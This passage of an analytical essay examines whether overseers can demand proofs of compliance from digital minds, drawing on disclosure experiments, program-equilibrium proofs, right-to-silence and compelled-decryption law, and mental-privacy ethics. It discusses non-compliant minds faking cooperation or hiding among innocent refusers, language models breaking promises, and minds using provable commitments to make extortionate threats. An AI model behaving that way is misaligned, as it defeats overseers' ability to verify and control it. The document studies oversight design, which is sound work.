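An overseer can make refusals more informative by removing innocent reasons for refusing. Suppose that of the 180 compliant refusers, 90 have no proof, 45 lack the resources for one, 27 want privacy and 18 object on principle. These figures are invented, because nobody has data on the motives of digital minds.

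| What the overseer does | Compliant refusers left | Share of refusers that don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 36% |
| Pays for the computing | 135 | 43% |
| Also offers an adequate zero-knowledge proof | 108 | 48% |
| Also admits only minds built to have proofs | 18 | 85% |

In this example, designing minds to have proofs of their compliance helps more than money and cryptography do. This can't be done for minds that already exist, and it would be hard to do for brain emulations.

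### Is a refusal a confession?

The essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that a machine's refusal to be verified is a confession if the method demonstrably reveals nothing the machine has a legitimate reason to withhold. By "machines" it means institutions such as companies and governments as well as AI systems, and it claims that none of them have privacy rights. For example, it says a government's refusal "tells you everything the audit would have" if the government blocks a secure check on whom it has under surveillance.

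The essay's best example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Exchanges had said they couldn't prove they held their customers' money without exposing private data. A method based on hash trees then let customers check that an exchange had counted their balances, without seeing anyone else's. The exchange Kraken adopted it and FTX did not. When FTX collapsed in 2022, it turned out to have spent billions of dollars of its customers' deposits.

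This example nearly meets the assumptions of the unraveling argument. A solvent exchange has the money and can show it at modest cost, so few solvent exchanges should need to refuse. But one insolvent exchange's refusal is weak evidence about refusals in general. To estimate how strongly a refusal suggests insolvency, we would need to know how many solvent exchanges also did not adopt the method.

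The essay's condition deals with only one of the four innocent reasons a digital mind might refuse. A method that leaks nothing removes privacy as a reason, but some compliant minds will still have no proof, lack the computing power to produce one, or object to being asked. The claim would be right if no compliant mind ever refused. Even in the favourable case where 85% of refusers are non-compliant, an audit of all 118 refusers would clear 18 of them, so the overseer learns less from a refusal than from an audit. An audit could also show which rule a mind had broken and how badly.

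The essay includes many caveats, such as the difficulty of ensuring that a machine hasn't chosen which data to submit. One commenter objects that some of the essay's examples involve too much data for a zero-knowledge proof, and that proving cryptocurrency balances is "very much easy mode". Another points out that a sufficiently cautious organization sees any outside access as a security risk, so the people who propose the check often have to show that it is safe.

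The essay makes a better suggestion for cases where no adequate proof method exists: see whether the machine will help build one. A compliant mind without a proof can still help the overseer search for one, so a refusal to help is harder to excuse than a missing proof. However, a non-compliant mind could pretend to help, and a mind that objects to the whole arrangement would probably decline.

### How people interpret silence

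Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired participants at random and drew a secret number from 1 to 5. One player, the sender, saw the number and could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for guesses closer to the truth, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

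If the unraveling argument held, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would guess 1 when they saw a blank. A 2018 version of the paper gives the results for the 324 participants in the main sessions. Some participants kept the same role throughout, and others got a random role each round. One group also learned the true number and the receiver's guess after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Random roles, no feedback | Random roles, feedback |
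|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average unreported number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders with high numbers nearly always reported them, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet when there was no feedback. They were right to do so, because receivers who saw a blank guessed 2.2 or 2.3 on average. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. In the group with fixed roles, receivers thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%. Many people who made this mistake as receivers had played shrewdly as senders.

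Jin and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the receivers. Receivers' losses did not change significantly when they were paid ten times as much, or when they were given the overall reporting rate for each number after the 45 rounds. Feedback after every round helped. By the last 15 rounds, receivers in that group guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46, whereas those with fixed roles and no feedback guessed 2.18 when the true average was 1.59.

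The researchers repeated the experiment with 84 new participants and numbers from 1 to 10. Receivers again guessed too high after a blank, averaging 3.4 when the true average was 2.6. Some older experiments found more complete unraveling. In one from 1989, receivers bid against each other in auctions, and both prices and the quality of undisclosed goods unraveled. Evidence from real markets agrees better with the newer results. Jin and colleagues cite findings that film distributors tend to withhold their worse films from critics and that audiences don't fully allow for this.

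An overseer of digital minds is likely to get poor feedback. It may never learn which refusers would have broken the rule if it confines them all, and a violation by one it releases may stay hidden for years. The overseer is therefore more like the receivers who got no feedback, which suggests that it might not take refusals seriously enough.

But the experiment leaves out the main complication, which is that an innocent sender may be unable to report. Every sender could report every number at no cost, so the only innocent refusers were those who were indifferent or made mistakes. Receivers who had learned to distrust every blank would do badly if 20% of good senders had no way to report. An overseer could also be too distrustful out of fear, since a dangerous mind could do far more harm than a bad guess in a laboratory, where participants earned $26.60 on average.

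### The hidden costs of control

Even when every compliant mind has a proof and supplies it, demanding that proof might make the minds less cooperative in other ways. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested for this effect in people. An agent started with 120 points and chose how many to give up, and a principal received two points for each point given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free.

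A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so setting a minimum should never hurt a principal who faces one. But many agents were generous when left free and gave less under control. With a minimum of 5 points, controlled agents gave about 12 on average, compared with about 25 from free agents. A minimum of 20 was high enough to roughly offset this reaction, and controlled agents gave about as much as free ones. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

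In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the low and medium versions of the experiment four times, with 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the outcome as mixed. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran a version with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People's resentment of control thus affected their choices more when acting on it cost them nothing.

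A proof requirement resembles a low minimum, because it covers only part of what the overseer wants. An agent might prove that it never refunds more than $100 but stop volunteering warnings about suspicious customers, which no rule requires. Suppose a requirement prevents all 100 non-compliant minds from doing harm worth h each, but each of the 900 compliant minds then gives c less in voluntary help. The requirement is worthwhile only if h is more than nine times c. A rule against building weapons would easily meet this condition, but a rule about the format of reports might not.

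How people react also depends on how the control comes about:

- Schnedler and Vadovic found that hidden costs vanish when people consider the control legitimate.
- Kessler and Leider found that when two people rely on an informal agreement, a minimum that they have both accepted often doesn't reduce effort.
- *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports hidden costs even when the principal and agent have the same financial interests, but the costs were smaller when the control came from impersonal rules.
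- De Chiara, in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, found that people react worse to control by their direct superior than to control by someone further up.

Together, these results favour requiring proof from every mind of a given kind under a general rule, preferably one the minds helped write. A supervisor who singles out one mind and demands a proof from it signals distrust much more clearly.

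Participants in these experiments never had to prove anything, though. A minimum removes options, while a proof requirement takes time and may reveal private facts. A person might resent one more than the other, but the results don't show which.

### What a mind gains by being able to prove

A mind that can prove its intentions may also benefit from doing so. Suppose an overseer confines 1,000 minds, 900 of them compliant. The overseer gains 5 units by releasing a compliant mind and loses 100 by releasing a non-compliant one. If it can't tell them apart, releasing a mind has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 units, so it keeps them all confined, including the 900 that comply. If 720 of the compliant minds supply proofs, the overseer can free those 720 and gain 3,600 units.

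A promise wouldn't prove that a digital mind is compliant, because non-compliant minds would make the same promise. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. According to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), leading language models easily break public promises when it is in their interest. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which some models chose contracts and others chose how much effort to make. The models favoured enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust.

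The gains can be larger when both parties are programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

In 2004, Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's text. A player can submit "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It is fragile because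 one extra space in either program makes both players defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, replaced the comparison of texts with a proof about behaviour. Its program FairBot searches for a proof, in a theory such as T, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since T is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

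It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, because each is waiting for a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. (If P is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.) Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

1. If T proves P, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
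2. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out in T, so T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
4. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The two programs needn't have the same text, so different designers can write them. Critch later proved a version of the result for programs that search only proofs up to a certain length, as any real program must. Self-reference helps the two programs cooperate here, although it left the contradiction-searching mind without a proof of its compliance.

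The theorem assumes that each program has the other's true text. A digital mind would have to show that the text it handed over was the program it was running, which is as hard here as it is for an overseer. The mind would also give up a lot of privacy, although it might be able to commit to its program and prove in zero knowledge that the hidden program cooperates. A neural network with billions of parameters is also harder to reason about than a simple program like FairBot.

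Provable commitments also make threats credible. Tennenholtz's method can enforce almost any outcome in which both players get at least what they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could commit to cooperating half the time if the other always cooperates, and to always defecting otherwise. If the other gives in, the first gets 4 on average and the other gets 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would get if both defected. A mind that could prove it would never open the safe might also be able to prove that it would open the safe unless someone paid it. An overseer might therefore want to encourage some kinds of commitment and forbid others.

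A human overseer can't take part in these exchanges as an equal, because nobody can read a person's program. The mind could prove that it will keep its side of a bargain, but it would have to trust the overseer's promise of release, or rely on a court or another institution to enforce that promise.

### From people to digital minds

Unlike the unraveling argument and the theorems about programs, the laboratory results depend on human psychology. The closest available evidence on whether those results also hold for digital minds comes from language models.

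In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a disclosure game in which the receiver could check some claims but not others. Checking used up a limited budget, and a sender was penalised if a reliable check contradicted its claim. The settings were recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. In one insurance example, the sender reported a lab test and a diagnosis but left out the patient's risk factors. The receiver treated the omission as suspicious but drew the wrong conclusion from it and judged the claim too favourably.

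Models that did well as senders often did badly as receivers, and vice versa. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, many of whom hid numbers shrewdly but were too trusting when others did the same. Giving the receiving models a summary of successful play from earlier games made them harder to mislead, which suggests that experience can help models too.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models evidence from historical criminal trials in London and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without special instructions, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Smaller models followed it less closely. The models eventually received all the evidence, so the results don't show how they would judge a case in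 which someone had withheld some of it. The results therefore give only limited support to the idea that a large model would make a better overseer than a person.

Digital minds' reactions to control are harder to predict. A faithful brain emulation should resent distrust about as much as the person it came from. A mind trained on human writing might act as if it resented distrust, whether or not it felt anything. Designers might also be able to build a mind that doesn't react this way at all.

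Researchers could have language models play Kosfeld and Falk's game, but the results would be hard to interpret. The hidden costs of control were largest among people whose choices didn't affect their pay, and a language model usually gains nothing from points in a game. A model that became less generous under control might only be imitating people whose pay wasn't at stake. A better test would give the model something that affects its later work, such as computing time, and measure how much of it the model gives up when the overseer demands a proof and when the overseer doesn't.

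## Legal practice on silence and the burden of proof

Courts and regulators have long dealt with people who can't or won't prove their innocence. They separate two questions that a proof requirement for digital minds combines. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inadequate, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. In an English or American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil lawsuits, the person who sues bears the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

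A proof requirement puts the burden on the mind and sets a higher standard than any court does. An overseer could make these two choices separately, for example by keeping the burden on the mind but accepting test results as evidence.

### Who has to prove

Licensing reverses the burden that applies in criminal trials. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show that the drug is safe and provide evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. If the evidence is poor, the regulator can keep the drug off the market without proving that it does harm. The maker of a new airliner must likewise show that the design meets the safety rules. Who bears the burden is partly a political choice, since the agency that licenses drugs generally has to prove that a dietary supplement is unsafe before banning it, even though people ingest both drugs and supplements.

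Trials and licensing differ partly because of how harmful each kind of error is. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. In the earlier example of confined minds, a wrong release harmed the overseer 20 times as much as a right one helped, so the overseer should release a mind only when the probability of compliance is above about 95%. When the evidence falls short of these thresholds, the defendant goes free but the mind stays confined.

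Another reason is access to evidence. A drug company runs the clinical trials and knows how it makes the drug, while an innocent defendant may be able to say only that they were at home alone. Timing also matters, because a criminal trial concerns a particular past act, whereas a licence is meant to prevent harm that could reach thousands of people before anyone notices.

Confining a digital mind until it proves its compliance has a similar purpose to licensing, but its effect resembles imprisonment. When the American government confines people for what they might do, it usually bears the burden of proof. To hold a defendant before trial as too dangerous to release, or to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will, it generally needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases but a lower one than in criminal trials.

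Licensing also doesn't require certainty. For large airliners, regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so manufacturers rely largely on analysing the design and testing its parts. An overseer could accept similar evidence from digital minds that have no formal proof of compliance.

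### How silence might protect the innocent

In American criminal law, courts can't punish suspects for refusing to answer questions that might incriminate them, and juries generally can't treat a refusal during a police interrogation or at trial as evidence of guilt. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected in the nineteenth century that only the guilty benefit from a right to silence, because innocent people want to speak.

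In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, Seidmann and Stein (2000) accept that mainly guilty people stay silent but argue that innocent people benefit when the guilty do so. If juries could treat silence as a sign of guilt, guilty suspects would lie instead, and juries would have less reason to believe innocent suspects who tell the truth but can't corroborate it. Economists call this pooling, because the two groups become hard to tell apart.

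In their numerical example, a witness has met the suspect once, either at the crime or on one of three innocent occasions. The witness is honest but sometimes confuses an innocent occasion with the crime:

- If the suspect is guilty, the witness reports "occasion 1 or the crime" with probability 5/12. The corresponding reports for occasions 2 and 3 each have probability 7/24.
- If the suspect is innocent, the witness either clears them or reports "the true occasion or the crime". The second report has probability 5/12 for occasion 1, and 7/24 for each of the others.

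A guilty suspect who lies must give an innocent account before learning what the witness will say. If the account doesn't match the witness's testimony, the jury convicts.

Suppose that there are 1,000 such suspects. Of these, 720 are guilty, 70 met the witness on occasion 1, and 105 did so on each of the other occasions. Juries convict when they are at least 90% sure. If everyone responds rationally, the model gives these results:

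| | With a right to silence | If silence counts as guilt |
|---|---|---|
| What the 720 guilty suspects do | All stay silent | 630 claim occasion 1 and 90 claim another |
| Guilty suspects acquitted | 420 | 210 |
| Innocent suspects convicted | 0 | About 9 |

When suspects have the right to silence, only innocent suspects speak, so juries can believe them. A jury that ignores a suspect's silence is 91% sure of guilt after the report about occasion 1 and convicts, but it is only 87% sure after either of the other reports and acquits. A guilty suspect who stays silent therefore has a 58% chance of acquittal, which is higher than any lie would give.

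Without the right to silence, so many guilty suspects claim occasion 1 that a suspect whose story matches is still 90% likely to be guilty. At that probability juries are indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in equilibrium they convict 30% of these suspects, including some who are telling the truth.

The right saves about nine innocent people in this example but frees 210 more guilty ones, or 24 for each innocent person saved. A jury that convicts at a 90% threshold accepts freeing only nine guilty people to spare one innocent person. The argument shows that innocent people can benefit from a right they never use, but not that this benefit outweighs the harm of freeing more guilty people. Seidmann and Stein leave that question open. They also limit their claim to cases where the evidence is of intermediate strength, because guilty suspects confess when it is very strong, and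 innocent ones don't need the help when it is weak.

### Do suspects behave this way?

In *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, Bibas (2003) objects that 80 to 90% of American suspects talk to the police. Only about 6% of people charged with serious crimes go to trial, so most suspects have little reason to plan for a jury. A successful lie can end an investigation, while silence makes the police investigate further. Lies are also safer than the model assumes, because most are simple denials like "I didn't do it". In one study of 173 interrogations, 79 suspects denied guilt or said nothing incriminating, and the police didn't trap any of them in a demonstrably false alibi.

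Seidmann and Stein recognized that most suspects talk, and explained this by saying that many underestimate the danger of lying. Bibas replies that they can't dismiss the behaviour of more than 80% of suspects as irrational when their theory assumes suspects are rational. This is a strong objection, because if most guilty suspects lie anyway, juries have little reason to trust a suspect merely for speaking.

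Van Kessel, in *Quieting the Guilty and Acquitting the Innocent*, points out a tension in the theory. The more reliably guilty people stay silent, the more reason jurors have to treat silence as a sign of guilt. If jurors do this despite instructions not to, guilty suspects lose their reason for staying silent. Van Kessel also argues that few innocent people would benefit. An innocent person would benefit only if the evidence against them were of intermediate strength, they had no corroboration, and the guilty people who now stay silent were good liars.

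*The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent: A Response to Critics* (Stein, 2008) defends the theory on empirical and methodological grounds and argues that no other rationale explains American law on self-incrimination as coherently. The theory does explain several rules well. For example, it explains why courts can compel a suspect to give blood but not testimony, because a guilty person can invent a story but can't invent a blood type. However, the theory could fit these rules and still be wrong about how suspects behave.

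Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, drops the assumption that innocent people can always speak safely. An innocent suspect may misremember a date, or a mistaken witness may contradict a true alibi. Suppose there is a 30% chance that evidence would contradict the suspect's true story and a 20% chance that other evidence would incriminate the suspect. If a jury can't convict a silent suspect without incriminating evidence, silence is then safer.

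In Leshem's model, the right to silence protects innocent people who stay silent as well as those who speak. The right still makes verdicts less accurate overall, because juries have to ignore useful information. The model suits digital minds better than Seidmann and Stein's, because a compliant mind may also have reason to fear a faulty check. If an overseer treats a rejected proof as worse than no proof, a bug in the proof system could make silence a compliant mind's best option.

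### What happened in England

In 1994, Parliament allowed English and Welsh courts to draw inferences when defendants relied on facts they had failed to mention to the police, or when they refused to testify. Bucke, Street and Brown studied the effects for the government in *Right of Silence*. Seidmann and Stein compare the 1,227 suspects in that study, from eight police stations, with 1,785 suspects in an earlier study at the same stations. The share who refused to answer any questions fell from 10% to 6%, and the share who refused to answer some fell from 13% to 10%.

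Admissions did not increase. Some officers said that suspects gave them more "flannel", or evasive talk. Most lawyers interviewed by Bucke and colleagues agreed that fewer defendants were declining to testify at trial. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998), people accused of serious offences still used silence more than others did.

Seidmann and Stein take these results as support for their theory, which predicts that suspects who lose the right to silence will switch from silence to denials, not confessions. But the study doesn't show how many of the new denials were false, whether juries trusted innocent defendants less, or whether wrongful convictions increased. Other things were changing too, since silence had apparently become more common in the years before the reform and lawyers changed their advice after it. Van Kessel adds that American suspects and lawyers might respond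 differently.

The reform did not make silence proof of guilt. Van Kessel cites European Court of Human Rights rulings that silence can't be the only or main basis for a conviction, and that a court may draw an inference from it only when the situation clearly calls for an explanation. A similar rule for digital minds would let an overseer treat a missing proof as one piece of evidence, but not punish a digital mind for that alone.

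### Ordering someone to decrypt a device

An order to unlock an encrypted phone is perhaps the closest legal analogy to demanding a proof from a digital mind. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. According to *Crypto & Law (part 2)* (Cohen, 2024), the protection covers only acts that are testimonial, compelled and incriminating. An act is testimonial if it communicates something the person knows or believes.

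The main precedent is *Fisher v. United States* (1976), in which tax investigators demanded documents. The Supreme Court held that handing over a document can itself be testimony, because it may reveal that the document exists, that the person has it, and that they believe it is the one requested. Lawyers call this the act-of-production doctrine. Under the foregone-conclusion doctrine, a court can still compel the act if the government already knows those facts, since the act then adds little to what it knows.

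*Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (Kerr, 2019) argues that entering a password implicitly states only that the person knows it. The government should therefore be able to compel someone to enter a password if it can prove independently that they know it. Kerr's rule doesn't require the government to know what is on the device. *Compelled Decryption and the Fifth Amendment* (Cohen and Park, 2018) points out that small technical differences can matter a great deal.

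*Can the Government Compel Decryption?*, by Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022), uses definitions from computer science to make the doctrine more precise. They put the burden on the government to show that it isn't relying on the person's truthfulness, and introduce the term "demonstrability" for acts that meet their test. Deniable encryption, in which different passwords decrypt the same file to different contents, is a difficult case. They conclude that a court could order the person to decrypt the file, but the person could choose which password to use.

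If an overseer followed Kerr's approach, it would have to show that a mind had a proof before penalizing it for withholding one. This would protect compliant minds that have no proof, but it would also protect many non-compliant minds, which have no proof either. A proof would also reveal that the mind complies, which is not a foregone conclusion, since the overseer wouldn't need the proof if it already knew. But the Fifth Amendment might not apply even to a mind with a person's rights, because a successful proof would clear the mind rather than incriminate it.

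### Verification dilemmas

In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), Bamberger, Canetti, Goldwasser, Wexler and Zimmerman consider situations in which people must either reveal private information to prove a fact or leave the fact unproved. For example, a loan applicant may have to disclose personal records, and a company negotiating a sale may have to show its secrets to a competitor. Zero-knowledge proofs can ease this dilemma by letting people prove a fact without revealing the private information behind it.

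Suppose a prosecutor relies on a DNA-matching program whose developer refuses to disclose the code. The developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the program, then prove in zero knowledge that this program produced the reported match from the laboratory's data. The defendant would know that nobody had altered the result or substituted another program. But the proof wouldn't show that the program is accurate or that the laboratory tested the right sample.

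Courts that adopted such proofs would have to decide which claims are worth proving, and judges and defendants would need independent experts to check the systems. Ordinary disclosure lets the other side find mistakes that nobody thought to ask about, but a narrow proof would leave them hidden. If private proofs were easy to produce, institutions might also start to demand proof where they now ask for nothing. A digital mind could then reveal less in response to each demand but face many more demands.

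### When the whole mind is open to inspection

Legal rules about silence assume that investigators can't read a suspect's memory. An overseer might be able to copy a digital mind's entire state, and the law doesn't make clear whether that would be more like taking blood or forcing testimony. Seidmann and Stein's theory suggests it would be more like taking blood, because the mind couldn't invent a false memory after the overseer had copied it. But unlike a blood sample, the copy could contain everything the mind had ever thought.

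Copying also blurs the distinction between knowing something and disclosing it. Scheffler notes that cryptographers, unlike lawyers, have an agreed formal definition of knowledge. Roughly, a program knows a secret if an efficient procedure can extract the secret by running the program, rewinding it and running it again. An overseer could do this to a digital mind, though not to a human suspect. The overseer could question a thousand copies from the same starting point, keep the most revealing answer, and leave the original with no memory of the interrogation.

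Sound proofs also change the pooling argument, because a non-compliant mind can't imitate a compliant one by offering a false proof. It can still claim to be one of the compliant minds that have no proof. If the overseer penalizes unexplained refusals and accepts excuses, non-compliant minds will make excuses, and honest explanations will become less believable. Seidmann and Stein's reasoning would then favour letting minds refuse without explanation. Allowing this would have little benefit if the overseer could check the excuses by examining the minds.

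Access to the whole computation also weakens one reason for putting the burden of proof on the mind. A drug company has evidence that the regulator lacks, but an overseer with a complete copy has all the facts and lacks only a proof based on them. The mind may still be better than the overseer at finding that proof, but the developer may be better placed than either, because it chose the design and may have kept records of why the design should be safe. Drug and aircraft licensing put the burden on the manufacturer. Similar rules for digital minds would require developers to prove that a design complies before they run it, so that no mind would lose its freedom because its developer had built it without a proof.

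## Philosophical arguments over the demand for proof

Even if developers bear the burden of proof, a digital mind could still object that nobody is entitled to the proof. This objection matters only if the mind has interests of its own. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, compares kicking a pyramid of pebbles with kicking a dog. Kicking the pyramid may wrong whoever built it, but not the pebbles, which have no preferences or well-being. Kicking the dog for no good reason is wrong even if its owner permits it. If a digital mind is like the pebbles, demanding a proof from it may waste money or expose its developer's secrets, but it doesn't wrong the mind.

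We may not know which comparison fits. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and hear what might be someone knocking inside. One admits that it could have been the wind, and the other takes this as a reason to start fumigating. Doubt is a better reason to take precautions than to go ahead, especially when the precautions are easy. For example, an overseer could ask only narrow questions and avoid making unnecessary copies of the mind. Legislators may not wait for an answer. According to MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, some US states have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI. But a ban settles only a mind's legal status, and the mind could still have interests that count morally.

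### Reasons for the demand

An overseer that needs some assurance can learn much less about a mind from a proof than from an inspection. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit on average. If the overseer already expects 90% of minds to comply, and every compliant mind supplies a proof, then an accepted proof conveys about 0.15 bits. Inspecting a mind with 10^15 bits of memory could expose all of them.

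The mind also keeps control of its own records, so an overseer can't lose or misuse them. This matters because a full record of a digital mind may be enough to run a second copy of it.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a kind of inspection that shares some of these advantages. A digital inspector with full access to a computer would report whether it found criminal activity, then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. This would work even for compliant minds that have no proof. However, everyone would have to trust that the inspector really forgets, and it would still know the computer's contents for a while. Privacy, a strong reason to prefer proofs to ordinary inspection, is therefore a weaker reason to prefer them to this kind.

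The other main reason for the demand is danger. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes quick, easy and exact copying as one of the most basic features of software, so a flaw in one mind could soon spread to ten thousand copies. A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person would do a year of thinking in less than nine hours. Police who act only after an offence might be too slow. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that freedoms such as freedom of thought and reproduction need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in these areas, much as campaign finance laws may limit a billionaire's freedom of speech.

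The argument from danger is weak when developers make it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) imagines a brain emulation called Emma, whose developer repeatedly tests, edits and deletes versions of her to make her safe. It argues that the developer can't call these deletions self-defence, because it created Emma knowing that she might be dangerous. A developer that builds a risky mind likewise has a weak case for making the mind pay for the proofs. Bystanders have a stronger claim to protection, since they did nothing to create the risk. This suggests that an overseer may demand proof on their behalf but should make the developer pay for it. Bostrom and Shulman propose compensating AIs for safety restrictions, perhaps years later, once strict measures are no longer needed.

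### Who may know and what one may think

Mental privacy is about who may know what someone thinks, while cognitive liberty, or freedom of thought, covers what they may think. An article in Discover magazine describes this as the difference between "read access" and "write access" to the brain. Both ideas are central to the debate over "neurorights", which are proposed protections against technology that reads or alters brains. *Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023) surveys this debate.

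Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich (2026), in *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy*, express both rights in formal logic. In words, Alice's rights concerning some belief are:

- Freedom of thought: everyone else has a duty to Alice not to make it impossible for her to hold the belief.
- Mental privacy: some party, such as a company, has a duty to ensure that Alice can prevent others from knowing whether she holds it.

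Zero-knowledge proofs can protect mental privacy but not freedom of thought. When Emma starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, her developer deletes the belief. An overseer could get the same result by demanding a property proof that no run of Emma's program reaches this belief. Even if the proof revealed nothing else about her, it could exist only if she were unable to form the belief. Such a demand is more restrictive than a law against an opinion, because people can still hold opinions that the law forbids. Demanding an execution proof would be less restrictive, since it would show only that Emma hadn't formed the belief during one run.

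The two rights also depend on each other. In *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, Rainey, Martin and colleagues raise the concern that people whose thoughts are visible to others may lose the freedom to mull things over.

Pasetto and colleagues add that knowing someone's beliefs can make it possible to change them. In their example, a platform may not force Alice to believe that climate change is acceptable. But it learns that she would conclude this if she believed that last year was too cold, so it steers her into that belief and she draws the conclusion herself. A compliance checker that looked only for direct coercion about climate change would miss the harm. Similarly, an overseer could prevent a mind from ever questioning orders by prohibiting the belief that overseers make mistakes.

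The strength of legal protection can depend on which right is at stake. According to Pasetto and colleagues, other interests can typically override privacy protections, whereas people often describe freedom of thought as absolute. They add that only some beliefs may qualify for that protection.

### Is there a right to mental privacy?

People constantly work out what others are thinking, and we rarely consider this wrong. If you watch someone eat a biscuit and then hear her deny it, you know that she is lying, whether or not she wants you to. In *Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy* (2016), Ryberg argues that a right to mental privacy must therefore rest on some morally relevant difference between a brain scan and this everyday mind reading. He rejects four candidates:

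- Directness: a scan is also indirect, because it relies on machines and theories. Saying that the methods differ doesn't explain why the difference matters.
- Reliability: any threshold would be arbitrary, and some everyday inferences, such as the one about the biscuit, are already very reliable.
- Control: a person in a scanner can spoil the image by moving their tongue, or choose what to think about, while someone who blushes often can't help it.
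- Amount of information: it is hard to say how to measure this or how much would be too much. A rule that allowed two minutes of mind reading but not two and a half would be arbitrary.

These objections are weaker for digital minds. An overseer could pause a mind and read its memory, so the mind would not have to do anything equivalent to moving its tongue. The overseer could also learn far more than a blush reveals. Any exact limit on the amount of information might be arbitrary, but some amounts would still be clearly too much, just as some speeds are clearly dangerous even though the exact speed limit is arbitrary.

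*Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* distinguishes the science-fiction idea of simply viewing someone's thoughts from the ordinary ways people understand each other. Reading a digital mind's complete memory is closer to viewing its thoughts, although the overseer would still have to interpret what it found. A proof of one narrow fact is closer to ordinary understanding, so Ryberg's argument supports demanding proofs better than it supports inspecting whole minds.

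López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnar-Gabor (2024), in *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy*, defend mental privacy against sceptics, defining it as the principle that people should control access to their neural data and to what others can learn by analysing it. Blushing is a difficulty for this definition because it reveals feelings without the person's control. A defender could reply that the right prohibits only techniques designed to get around someone's control, which would forbid copying a mind's memory but allow noticing a blush.

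*The irrelevance of a moral right to privacy for biomedical moral enhancement* is more sceptical. It treats a moral right to privacy as a right that others not acquire certain true beliefs about us, and separates this from how they acquire or use those beliefs. Ryberg similarly allows that forced mind reading may be wrong for reasons other than privacy. An overseer that threatens to confine a mind unless it proves what it thinks may therefore wrong the mind by threatening it, even if learning the answer would be harmless.

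### Rules about thoughts

A rule against opening a safe leaves a mind free to think about safes, but a rule against planning to open one could prevent it from advising a bank on security, which requires working out what a burglar might do. Someone would have to define the difference between planning a burglary and imagining one, which is as hard as defining the mental states involved in deception. Criminal law generally punishes people for their intentions only when those people have also done something.

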